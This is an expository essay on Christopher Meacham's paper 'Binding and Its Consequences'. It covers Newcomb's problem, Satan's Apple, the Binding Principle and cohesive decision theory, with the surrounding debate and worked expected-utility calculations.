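# Christopher Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" and choosing by plan

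## What the paper asks, and the ideas it uses

Decision theory is the study of what a person ought to do, given what she believes and values. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) asked whether a decision rule is at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they cannot commit themselves in advance, and he answered that it is. He counted such disasters against the standard theory of rational choice but did not conclude that the theory is wrong. He allowed that some form of it may still be the most plausible rule overall.

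Meacham's paper replies to *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), which *Mind* published in revised form in 2004. They described people who follow the standard theory and are ruined by a series of choices that each look sensible, but they still defended the theory. Meacham thought the defence failed, and as part of his case he proposed a rival rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do.

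### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is so. A utility is a number that measures how much she values a possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is given that act. In Meacham's notation:

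EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum is over all possibilities w, where u(w) is the utility of w and cr(w : a) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that she does a. According to standard decision theory, an agent should at each choice take the act with the highest expected utility by her current beliefs and values.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of a student who is 90 per cent confident that she will pass an exam if she studies, and 20 per cent confident if she does not. Passing after study is worth 1 to her and failing after study −8; passing without study is worth 5 and failing without it −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She would be wrong to reason that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would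 rather not have studied, because studying affects whether she passes.

The colon in Meacham's formula is a placeholder that two theories fill in differently. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome conditional on the act, which is how likely the outcome is once one learns that the act occurs. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about. The two usually agree, but one event can be evidence of another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but has no effect on it.

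Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, presents a choice in which this gap matters. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone.

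A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Her choice can't change what is already in the box, so if p is her credence that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000p to her and two boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is more for any value of p. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If she is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right, and values money in proportion to its amount, one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two boxes are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so she takes one box.

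Philosophers have disagreed about the case for more than fifty years. Those who take one box point to all the people who did so and left with a million. Those who take both ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants her to get as much as possible. Whatever the friend sees, the friend will advise taking both. Meacham's argument does not depend on who is right, because the problem he is interested in affects both theories.

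### Satan's Apple

That trouble arises over a series of choices, and many of the familiar cases involve some oddity in what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always means to save for retirement but prefers to spend whenever there is a chance to save. In other cases, the person is careless. In one puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a man in Purgatory agrees to spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven. He gets the same offer every evening, always accepts, and so never leaves Hell. They argue that he goes wrong by judging each offer without asking which later offers he would accept. They then devised a case in which the agent has steady preferences and does think ahead.

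Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She faces no penalty for taking finitely many. If she takes infinitely many, she still eats them but must leave the Garden of Eden. In the original version, Eve simply cares first about staying and second about eating as much apple as possible. Meacham adds numbers to these preferences. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while expulsion is worth -10. Satan offers the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered them all within two minutes.

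Consider the first piece, and let x be the value of whatever other pieces Eve ends up eating.

| | She takes finitely many others | She takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Take piece 1 | x + 1/2 | x + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuse piece 1 | x | x − 10 |

Adding one piece to a finite number of pieces never makes the number infinite, so taking the first piece cannot be what gets Eve expelled. Taking it leaves her better off by 1/2 in either column. This reasoning would repeat the student's mistake if taking the first piece affected what she did about the rest, so Meacham stipulates that Eve regards each decision as independent of the others, causally if she is a causal decision theorist and evidentially if she is an evidential one. Both theories then require her to take the first piece. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, which is worth 1/4, and to every piece after it, so Eve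 takes them all. The pieces add up to one whole apple, worth 1, and expulsion takes away 10, which leaves her at −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and very nearly 1 if she had stopped after a hundred. She can work all of this out before Satan makes his first offer.

Arntzenius and colleagues treat the case differently according to whether Eve chooses all at once or piece by piece. If she makes a single decision about the whole apple, they think Satan's argument fails. They compare her to someone choosing an outfit who has a pair of green trousers that improves any combination of the other clothes. With finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, since otherwise swapping them in would improve it. But Eve has no best option, because any finite set of pieces can be improved by adding another, and the set of all the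 pieces is terrible. So although each piece is worth adding, it doesn't follow that she should choose them all. She should pick some large finite number of pieces, but there is no way to specify which number.

This solution is unavailable when the offers come one at a time, because Eve never faces the whole apple as one choice. What she should do depends on how she thinks her present choice will affect her later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she is sure her present choice has no such influence, she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself thrown out of the Garden. Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces does not help, because when the next piece arrives she is free to drop the resolution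 and has the same reason to take that piece as she had to take the others.

Arntzenius and colleagues know that this is hard to accept, so they offer an analogy. They replace Eve as the decision-maker with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each in charge of one piece and concerned only for Eve's good. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should likewise recommend taking theirs. Eve is then expelled, though no adviser has made a mistake. (An evidential decision theorist might disagree, because an adviser who thinks the others resemble him could treat his own refusal as a sign that they will refuse too. As causal decision theorists, they reject that reasoning.) The analogy is persuasive only to the extent that Eve's relation to her later selves resembles one adviser's relation to the next. It gives no reason to change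 their mind to a reader who thinks that one person's choices are more closely connected than those of strangers.

An infinite series of choices is not essential. In another of their cases there are only two. A lottery has fixed the values of two tickets, A and B, in such a way that whichever value the agent learns, the other ticket has the higher expected value. If she learns that A is worth $4, for instance, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, an expected gain of about 57 cents from switching. In the first round she learns the value of A and may pay a cent to receive the difference B − A. She then forgets the value of A, learns the value of B, and may pay a cent to receive A − B. Each payment looks worthwhile when she makes it. The two differences cancel, and she is down two cents for certain. (The infinity has moved into the lottery, whose prizes have no upper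 limit.)

Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to blame the agent in cases like these. They reject the suggestion that Eve's pattern of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, that a norm governing only whole sequences could not move anyone to act, and that an agent whose every choice is rational is beyond reproach as far as decision theory goes. Eve lacks the power to commit herself. Ulysses needed that power because he expected the Sirens to distort his values, but Eve would benefit from it even though her values never change. Agents in her position suffer, they write, "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They compare this with causal decision theorists' earlier claim that the predictor in Newcomb's problem punishes rational people and rewards irrational ones.

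### Two senses of binding

To bind oneself is to commit irrevocably now to a future course of action. Meacham points out that this could mean either of two things. A person who can bind herself might have extra acts available. Besides taking or refusing the first piece, Eve could immediately choose "the first hundred and no more", with the same result as taking a hundred pieces one by one and refusing the rest. Or she might have only the ordinary acts, but enough willpower that she always carries out whatever she plans.

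The 2004 argument makes sense only in terms of the extra acts. It relies on the claim that followers of standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves, and willpower would not make them do better. Suppose that a strong-willed Eve follows the standard theory at every choice. If she plans to do as the theory requires, she takes every piece, just as a weak-willed Eve would. If she plans to stop at a hundred, she cannot carry out the plan and still follow the theory, which requires her to take the hundred-and-first.

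The text of the earlier paper supports Meacham. Arntzenius and colleagues write that an Eve who can bind herself has more than two options at the first piece, and that once she has used this power she has no decisions left to make. They do mention that the capacity might take the form of becoming a person who will follow a plan unreflectively, but becoming that person is still something one does now, so it belongs among one's present acts. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton, which executes the plan and decides nothing. Schwarz also takes Arntzenius and colleagues to hold that an ideally rational agent needs this capacity. This reading is hard to reconcile with their statement that lacking the capacity is not a deficiency in rationality.

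Meacham uses decision trees to make the idea of extra acts precise. For him, a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. A decision tree has a decision problem at each branching point and a branch for each available act. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns every possible decision problem one of its available acts. Eve knows which piece she is being offered, so her credences change from one offer to the next, and a strategy can therefore assign taking to the hundredth offer and refusing to the next.

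To turn an ordinary tree into one for an agent who can bind herself, Meacham adds new acts at every branching point, one for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act leads directly to the final outcome the agent would have reached by following that strategy from that point on. He calls the enlarged tree the binding closure of the original. The outcomes need to match only in the respects that matter, because reaching an outcome by one choice is never quite the same as reaching it by many. He also allows acts that bind the agent on some later choices and leave others open.

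In the enlarged tree, Eve can avoid ruin by binding herself to eat a finite number of pieces. There is still no best act, since binding herself to a hundred and one pieces beats binding herself to a hundred. Meacham therefore lets an agent choose any act whose expected utility is within some tiny margin of the upper limit. Binding herself to a large enough finite number of pieces meets that standard, so the theory that required Eve's ruin in the original tree now permits her to stay in the Garden and eat almost the whole apple.

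### The Binding Principle

Meacham draws the Binding Principle, the claim his paper examines, from this contrast. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result of a decision theory does not count against the theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Eve's expulsion is such a result, so anyone who accepts the principle can set it aside. Meacham later rejects the principle.

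The wording of the Binding Principle is Meacham's own. Arntzenius and colleagues never state the principle, though Meacham reports that they confirmed to him that it captures their position. (A draft from the year before, Meacham's (2009) *Binding and Its Consequences*, reports confirmation from only one of them, who was speaking for himself.) The confirmation matters because the principle goes beyond their text. The 2004 paper says explicitly that an agent led to ruin may be perfectly rational, which is a judgment about the agent, whereas the principle is about how to judge theories. Someone could agree that Eve has done everything the correct theory requires and still count her expulsion as some evidence that the theory is not the correct one.

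The principle also needs a restriction, which Meacham credits to Elga. A rule could require people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they cannot. Its absurd results would arise only for people who cannot bind themselves, but that would not excuse the rule. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, utilities and options. Standard decision theory, whether causal or evidential, is such a rule.

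## When a bad outcome counts against a decision rule

The Binding Principle would protect standard decision theory from other objections besides Satan's Apple. Philosophers have complained that followers of a theory end up poorer than other people, that some other way of deciding can be better by a theory's own standard, and that a person following a theory can be unable to settle on a choice. Meacham shows that the principle changes how each complaint should be judged, and then argues that nobody should accept the principle.

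### The argument from wealth

Evidential decision theorists tend to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and causal decision theorists with a thousand, and both sides know this in advance. Allan Gibbard and William Harper put the evidential theorist's taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Meacham thinks that if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, we have some reason to favour the first theory.

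The usual reply is that the predictor rewards people it expects to act irrationally, so their money doesn't show that they chose rationally. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that a causal theorist can hold her position consistently. An evidential theorist will answer that an act that reliably earns a million in advance is the rational one. A better reply would show that the taunt works just as well against evidential theorists, and philosophers have built two cases meant to show this.

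Gibbard and Harper's case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the large box by the same rule, but the agent sees what it holds before she chooses. She should now take both boxes according to evidential as well as causal decision theory, because her choice is no longer evidence about contents she can see. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the large box empty and leave with $1,000. Someone who would take only the large box whatever she saw would usually leave with $1 million.

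In this case, if a person would take both boxes on seeing the million and only the large box on seeing that the large box is empty, no prediction about her could be right. If she would do the reverse, any prediction would be right. For this reason Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls such scenarios not entirely coherent. Meacham avoids both problems by excluding anyone whom the predictor could not get right and assuming that a predictor who would be right either way leaves the box empty.

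Frank Arntzenius supplied the other case in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the agent knows that the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. She bets on every game at these stakes:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Normally a bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal theorist ignores the announcement because it doesn't affect the game. She bets on the Yankees ten times and expects to win nine bets and lose one, for an expected gain of $7. An evidential theorist reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees, and if she is going to lose,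 she would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. She bets on the Red Sox all ten times and expects to win one bet and lose nine, for an expected loss of $7.

Ahmed and Price object in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) that the baseball example is subtly incoherent. If the example works, evidential theorists are richer in some situations and poorer in others, so their success in Newcomb's problem gives no general reason to prefer their theory.

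The Binding Principle would defeat both replies. An evidential theorist who can bind herself will commit to taking only the large box before she looks, since her commitment is strong evidence that the predictor has filled it. In the baseball case she will commit to the Yankees before she hears any announcement, and do as well as the causal theorist. Only evidential theorists who cannot bind themselves lose out, so under the principle their losses do not count against the theory.

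The principle does not protect causal theorists in the same way. If a causal theorist can bind herself before the predictor examines her, she has good reason to commit to one box, because the commitment affects the prediction. But suppose the predictor made its prediction before she was born. Nothing she does can influence it, so even if she can bind herself, she has no reason to give up the extra $1,000. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The principle cannot excuse her getting less money, because the cause is not an inability to bind. An evidential theorist in her position would still bind herself to one box, because she would treat the commitment as good news about the prediction. The principle therefore strengthens the case for evidential over causal decision theory, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists.

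A similar objection might be raised against the evidential theorist. Suppose her initial credences already include the contents of both boxes, so she never had a chance to bind herself in ignorance. She would take both boxes and get $1,000. Meacham answers that the taunt has no force here, because it counts against a theory only when the theory's followers can themselves expect to do better by choosing differently and still fail to do so, and this agent never expects taking one box to make her rich.

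### Whether a rule recommends itself

Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that one can also use a decision rule to choose a decision rule. Meacham uses an agent's credences and utilities to rank every comprehensive strategy by the expected utility of following it. A rule is self-recommending from that agent's perspective if the strategies that describe how a follower of the rule would behave are among the best by the rule's own measure.

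No sensible rule passes this test from every perspective, and Meacham sets aside three kinds of failure as harmless. In the first, an agent knows that a coin landed heads but also knows she will forget this before she can bet on it. Always betting on heads then looks better to her than following evidential decision theory, but only because she will have less information when she bets. In the second, an agent cares about the happiness of others but expects to care only about money in future, and she would rather her later self didn't act on those values. In the third, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. Under evidential decision theory, she should stay at home, even though the strategy of going and not drinking has a higher expected utility than staying at home.

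He therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization and keep the same utilities, and who are almost certain that they will not deviate from the rule. Updating by conditionalization means replacing each credence with the one they previously had conditional on the new evidence.

Both standard theories still fail for some of these agents. Before anyone has looked into the transparent boxes, evidential decision theory assigns a higher value to always taking the large box alone than to what its followers will do. Causal decision theory assigns a higher value to taking just the first hundred pieces of Satan's apple than to taking them all. Both failures disappear if the agents can bind themselves, because they can then commit to the better strategy. The failures are some reason to look for another rule, but only for someone who rejects the Binding Principle.

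### Dithering in Damascus

The remaining complaint is about causal decision theory. In Gibbard and Harper's story Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city weeks ago based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be. He will die only if he goes to the city where Death is waiting. Whichever city he decides on, he then has reason to think that Death is there, so causal decision theory ranks the other city higher. Meacham is not much troubled by this, since the situation is strange and the man still ends up in one city or the other.

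In 1986 Reed Richter suggested a version with worse consequences, which Meacham calls Dithering in Damascus. The man starts halfway between the cities and decides one step at a time. Either city is an hour's walk away, and night falls in five hours. If he is still in the desert then, Death's jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is also tired, hungry and thirsty, and wants to arrive as soon as possible. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is there, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He goes back and forth for four hours, until he has only just enough time to reach a city, and then heads for the nearer one.

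A clever traveller might foresee that he will turn back, and then a few steps towards Aleppo should not make him expect to arrive there. Meacham avoids this problem by adding that after each step the man may involuntarily take another in a random direction, and perhaps more after that. Being closer to a city then raises his chance of ending up there.

The man can know in advance that he will waste the four hours, and he wastes them anyway. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and commit to walking there. Under the Binding Principle, the bad outcome would again not count against the theory.

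### Meacham's case against the principle

Meacham compares the principle to an older defence of causal decision theory. Suppose the man in the original Damascus story could let a coin decide for him. Philosophers call this a mixed act, which gives each ordinary act a probability that is independent of what the acts would lead to. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man's chance of survival rises from almost nothing to a half, and the instability tends to disappear. A defender of causal decision theory could then argue that its odd results arise only for people who cannot randomise, and so are no reason to reject it. Meacham calls this the Mixed Acts Principle.

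He finds it implausible. The man in the original story has two options, whereas a man with a coin of adjustable bias has infinitely many. The second man is also in a far safer position, because the coin works only if Death, otherwise an astounding predictor, cannot predict how it will land. How well a theory does in this easier situation has no bearing on whether it gives a bad result in the harder one. Being able to randomise would be useful, but so would being omniscient, and nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

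Meacham makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. If Eve had extra acts available at every offer, she would face a different decision problem. Someone might reply that she would be all right if she could bind herself, but that would not make her ruin in her actual situation any less troubling.

Meacham suggests that the principle may seem plausible because it resembles a weaker claim, which he accepts: if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, that result doesn't count against any particular rule. He calls this claim "ought implies can", after the maxim that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It would help standard decision theory only if no rule could avoid the bad results without binding, but some rules can. Evidential decision theory avoids the instability in Damascus without a coin, and cohesive decision theory allows an Eve who cannot bind herself to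 stay in the Garden. The argument requires only that cohesive decision theory avoid the disaster, not that it be the correct rule. Eve's expulsion and the four wasted hours therefore still count against standard decision theory.

Schwarz accepts the comparison with randomising but draws the opposite lesson. He thinks ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he is "somewhat sympathetic" to the same claim about binding. On this view, an Eve who cannot commit herself is not the ideal agent that decision theory describes, and a defender of the decision rule could blame her ruin on that.

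*Why Be Random?* argues that a randomising device provably helps an agent with a finite memory, even an otherwise ideal one. But Meacham grants that the capacity to randomise is useful, and that does not show that a rational agent must have it. Randomising also does not always cure instability. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz discusses the absent-minded driver, who cannot remember whether he has already passed a junction. On one interpretation of the puzzle, the driver's decision remains unstable even if he may randomise.

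Even if an ideal agent could bind herself, Eve cannot, so Schwarz's position also leaves open whether she should take the next piece. Schwarz thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box. Binding doesn't change this, in his view, because a bound agent makes no decision when the time comes.

### Testing whole theories by their results

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) agrees with Meacham that Satan's Apple with binding acts is a different problem from the original. Greene also rejects the idea that Eve's situation punishes her for being unable to bind herself, and compares it to the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people whom it expects to take one box, whether or not that is irrational. Someone who cares only about the effects of individual acts should admit that rational people sometimes end up with bad outcomes. Greene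 suspects that Arntzenius and colleagues looked for something else to blame because they, too, felt that a good theory should not lead its followers to disaster.

Greene turns this feeling into a standard. Among people with the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs, and equal luck, Greene argues, those who still tend to do best are the most rational, since it would be odd if rationality were a further handicap. To find out who they are, a decision theorist should run thought experiments the way a scientist tests a drug. The result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If she varies the theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one box tend to get a million in both versions. Greene thinks that varying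 the theory is the right way to judge how rationally people decide.

The test excludes rewards that depend on the theory itself. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths are not evidence against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug would not show that the drug is useless. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causal theorists choose from a five-star menu while evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. He concludes that a difference in success matters only if everyone faces the same choice. This condition is stricter than Greene's and seems to rule out the transparent boxes, where a committed one-boxer usually sees a full box and other people usually see an empty one.

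Greene also sets aside predictions made before the agent was born. The agent's decision theory cannot have influenced them, so they test whatever produced the agent rather than how she decides. Meacham used a prediction of this kind to show that causal theorists stay poor even when they can bind themselves.

A calculation in Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points the same way. Sjölander ranks theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow each one. With the usual sums in Newcomb's problem, and a predictor accurate enough for evidential theorists to take one box, the score of a theory is:

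1,000 × (probability that its followers take both boxes) + 1,000,000 × (probability that the predictor expects one box)

Switching the population from evidential to causal decision theory adds $1,000, because everyone now takes both boxes. It also subtracts $1,000,000 times the resulting increase in the probability that the predictor expects them to take both. Causal decision theory therefore does better if that increase is less than 0.001 and worse if it is more. When the predictor acted before anyone in the population was born, the switch doesn't affect the prediction, and causal decision theory does better by $1,000.

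One-boxers could still be richer on average in that case, since whatever inclined them to take one box may also have led the predictor to expect it. But turning someone into a one-boxer would not make her richer. A causal theorist will think this settles the matter, while an evidential theorist will disagree because she does not think a choice has to cause a good outcome to be a good choice.

Neal tries to make the causal view more intuitive with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everyone, based on what the majority would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two towns have a hundred people each. In one town, eighty people take one box, so everybody there finds $1 million in the opaque box. In the other, eighty take both, so everybody there finds it empty. Across the two towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, yet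 within each town every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. A resident who does not know which town she is in, and considers herself typical, should be 80 per cent confident that her choice matches the majority's, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend one box.

Neal thinks that she should take both, and that the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem should too if the predictor relies on statistics about people like her. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, because he believes it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes in the box, so causal decision theory itself would recommend taking one box. The two-boxer in a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* gives another causalist answer to the taunt, saying that the sign of rationality is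 the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have.

Schwarz has a more direct objection to judging theories by success. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon finds out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone now does best by taking both boxes. If they do, those who would take one box in the ordinary problem get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. Greene's ban on rewarding theories as such does not obviously exclude this demon, who rewards a disposition to act, much as Newcomb's predictor does. Schwarz adds that without more information about the world, nobody can say which of the two problems a person is more likely to face. Greene already suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem, and would judge an act by whichever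 theory does best in the problem at hand. This avoids a contradiction, but different theories may then do best in different problems.

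## How to choose an act by the best overall plan

Meacham needed cohesive decision theory only as a counterexample, but someone could also adopt it as a rule. An agent who follows it compares whole plans, rather than single acts as in standard decision theory, and does her part in the best plan, even if she had not thought of that plan beforehand.

### From strategies to acts

The procedure starts from the comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every possible decision problem. The agent works out the expected utility of following each strategy, using her initial credences and utilities instead of her present ones. She then takes the strategy with the highest score, finds the problem she now faces, and does the act that the strategy assigns to it. Meacham calls the score of a strategy its cohesive expected utility:

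CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

CS is the proposition that she acts in accordance with the strategy, and ic and iu are her initial credences and initial utilities. The colon is the same placeholder as in the ordinary expected utility formula, so the rule has a causal and an evidential version. Meacham means the rule to settle which act an agent ought to do, not how she should reason when she decides, so it doesn't matter that nobody could search through every strategy.

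The rule takes account of what the agent has learned, because her current credences are part of the decision problem. For example, one strategy is to take an umbrella if she expects rain and leave it at home if she expects sun. She ranks the strategies without using what she has learned, then uses it to find which act the best strategy assigns her.

Suppose the boxes are transparent again, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the strategies are ranked evidentially. Someone who always takes only the large box will find it full 99 per cent of the time, so her strategy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who always takes both will find the large box empty 99 per cent of the time, so her strategy is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under Meacham's rule, an agent who sees the million should therefore leave the $1,000, although under both standard theories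 she should take it. Meacham lists this among the rule's counterintuitive consequences.

A strategy can also respond differently to a full box and an empty one, and Meacham needs special assumptions about the predictor to deal with such strategies. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version of the case that doesn't need these assumptions. In this version, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full, regardless of what she would do if she saw the large box empty.

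| Strategy | Meacham's version | Yudkowsky and Soares's version |
|---|---|---|
| Always the large box alone | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Large box alone if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Both if the large box is full, large box alone if it is empty | may not play | $10,010 |

In the second version, the best plan is to leave the $1,000 behind when the large box is full and take it when the large box is empty. Taking it when the box is empty adds $10 to the plan's expected value, because the predictor has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the box empty by mistake. In both versions, an agent who sees the million should take only the large box.

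These calculations leave out the other problems a comprehensive strategy covers. This is usually harmless, because two strategies that differ only in what they prescribe for this case normally differ in value only if the case arises. Schwarz's demon in Newcomb's Revenge would be an exception, since he pays people for what they would do in a different problem. An agent who initially thought such demons likely enough would have to include them in the calculations.

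Meacham also gives a second formula, for an agent who may not know what her initial credences were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

She scores the strategy by each set of initial credences she might have had, then averages the scores, weighting each by her current credence that she started with that set. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that she initially believed the predictor to be 99 per cent reliable, and 40 per cent confident that she initially believed it to be 50 per cent reliable. Always taking only the large box scores 0.6 × 990,000 + 0.4 × 500,000 = 794,000. Always taking both boxes scores 0.6 × 11,000 + 0.4 × 501,000 = 207,000.

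The second formula also replaces her initial utilities with her current ones. If she once cared about other people's happiness and now cares only about money, the first formula tells her to act on her old values and the second on her new ones. The second formula's advice depends only on her current credences, utilities and options, so it has the same form as standard decision theory, and a rule of that form can therefore avoid requiring Eve's ruin.

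### Which initial credences to use

Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences". He prefers to take them as ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person. Initial credences could also be the beliefs the agent actually started life with, but Meacham finds this arbitrary, since it is unclear why her first beliefs should have more authority than, say, her last. Dennis Whitcomb suggested the third reading to him, which uses the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

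What an agent should do can depend on whether her initial credences are the ones she was born with or her ur-priors. For example, she might be born knowing that the large transparent box is full. If her initial credences are the ones she was born with, she expects to get $1,000 more by always taking both boxes than by always taking only the large one. If they are her ur-priors, her knowledge of the box counts as evidence and isn't used to rank plans, so she should take only the large box.

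Neither reading explains why an agent should defer to beliefs she no longer holds. Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that Meacham says little about this.

### Causal or evidential ranking

Anyone using the rule must also decide what the colon stands for. Greene tests the options on Newcomb's problem and on the smoking lesion. In the lesion case, Susan enjoys smoking and knows that it doesn't cause cancer. Smoking and cancer are correlated only because some people have a condition that tends to cause both. Greene thinks a good rule should favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem and allow Susan to smoke.

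On the evidential version of the rule, an agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box, but Susan should not smoke, because following a plan of not smoking is evidence that she lacks the condition. On the causal version, Susan may smoke, because none of her plans affects whether she has the condition. But the causal version has difficulty with Newcomb's problem, because a plan to take one box can bring about the million only if the predictor has not yet acted.

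Suppose the predictor made its prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent who sets aside all her evidence also sets aside her knowledge of the date, so she has to ask how likely it is that she stands before that moment. Call this probability p, and let the predictor be almost perfect. If she stands before the prediction, a plan to take one box gains her $999,000 compared with a plan to take both. If she stands after it, the plan costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of planning to take one box is:

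999,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p − 1,000

This is positive only if p is greater than 0.001. (With a 99 per cent predictor, the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.00102.)

Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence has any definite credence about where she is in time. Even if she has one, the advice depends on details that seem irrelevant. If the prediction came earlier in the range of dates she considers possible, p would be lower. If the small box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, p would have to exceed 0.1. Neither change affects which theories do best on Greene's test.

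Barnett takes this as a sign that the agent should imagine herself at an earlier time rather than with less evidence. In Barnett's theory, the agent keeps her current credences and asks what having a different policy would cause. Her policy is physical, located in the earliest system that faithfully carries out her way of deciding. In the usual Newcomb story, that system exists before the predictor studies it, so her policy can influence the prediction even though her act comes too late to do so.

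### When no strategy is best

Satan's Apple has no best strategy, so Meacham again accepts any strategy whose value is close enough to the upper limit. Here the limit is 1, the value of the whole apple, and a strategy of taking the first k pieces and refusing the rest falls short by 1/2ᵏ. Suppose the margin is a millionth of a unit. Stopping after nineteen pieces falls short by about 1.9 millionths, which is too much, but stopping after twenty falls short by only about 0.95 millionths, so any strategy that takes at least twenty pieces and then stops is acceptable.

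When Satan offers the fiftieth piece, Eve takes it under some acceptable strategies and refuses it under others, so she may do either. The same is true of every later piece, because there is always an acceptable strategy under which she takes that piece and then stops. If Eve keeps accepting, she never breaks the rule, but she is still expelled. Meacham claims only that his rule permits her to stop, and so never requires the acts that ruin her.

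Meacham thinks the rules of three other philosophers, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, can go further and oblige Eve to stop. On his account, they do so only if she has already planned or committed herself to stopping at a particular piece.

### Plans that someone actually made

In McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent keeps to a plan because she adopted it. Greene compares her resolution to an anchor that she drops when she sees which plan is best. Later, she does whatever was best as judged from that point. If she hears about Newcomb's predictor before it makes its prediction, she can resolve to take one box and then do so. But in the usual version of the problem, she learns of the prediction only when the boxes are in front of her. She has made no resolution, so she takes both, as a causal theorist would. Cohesive decision theory does not require her to know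 about the predictor in advance, and Meacham points out that it requires no willpower or foresight either.

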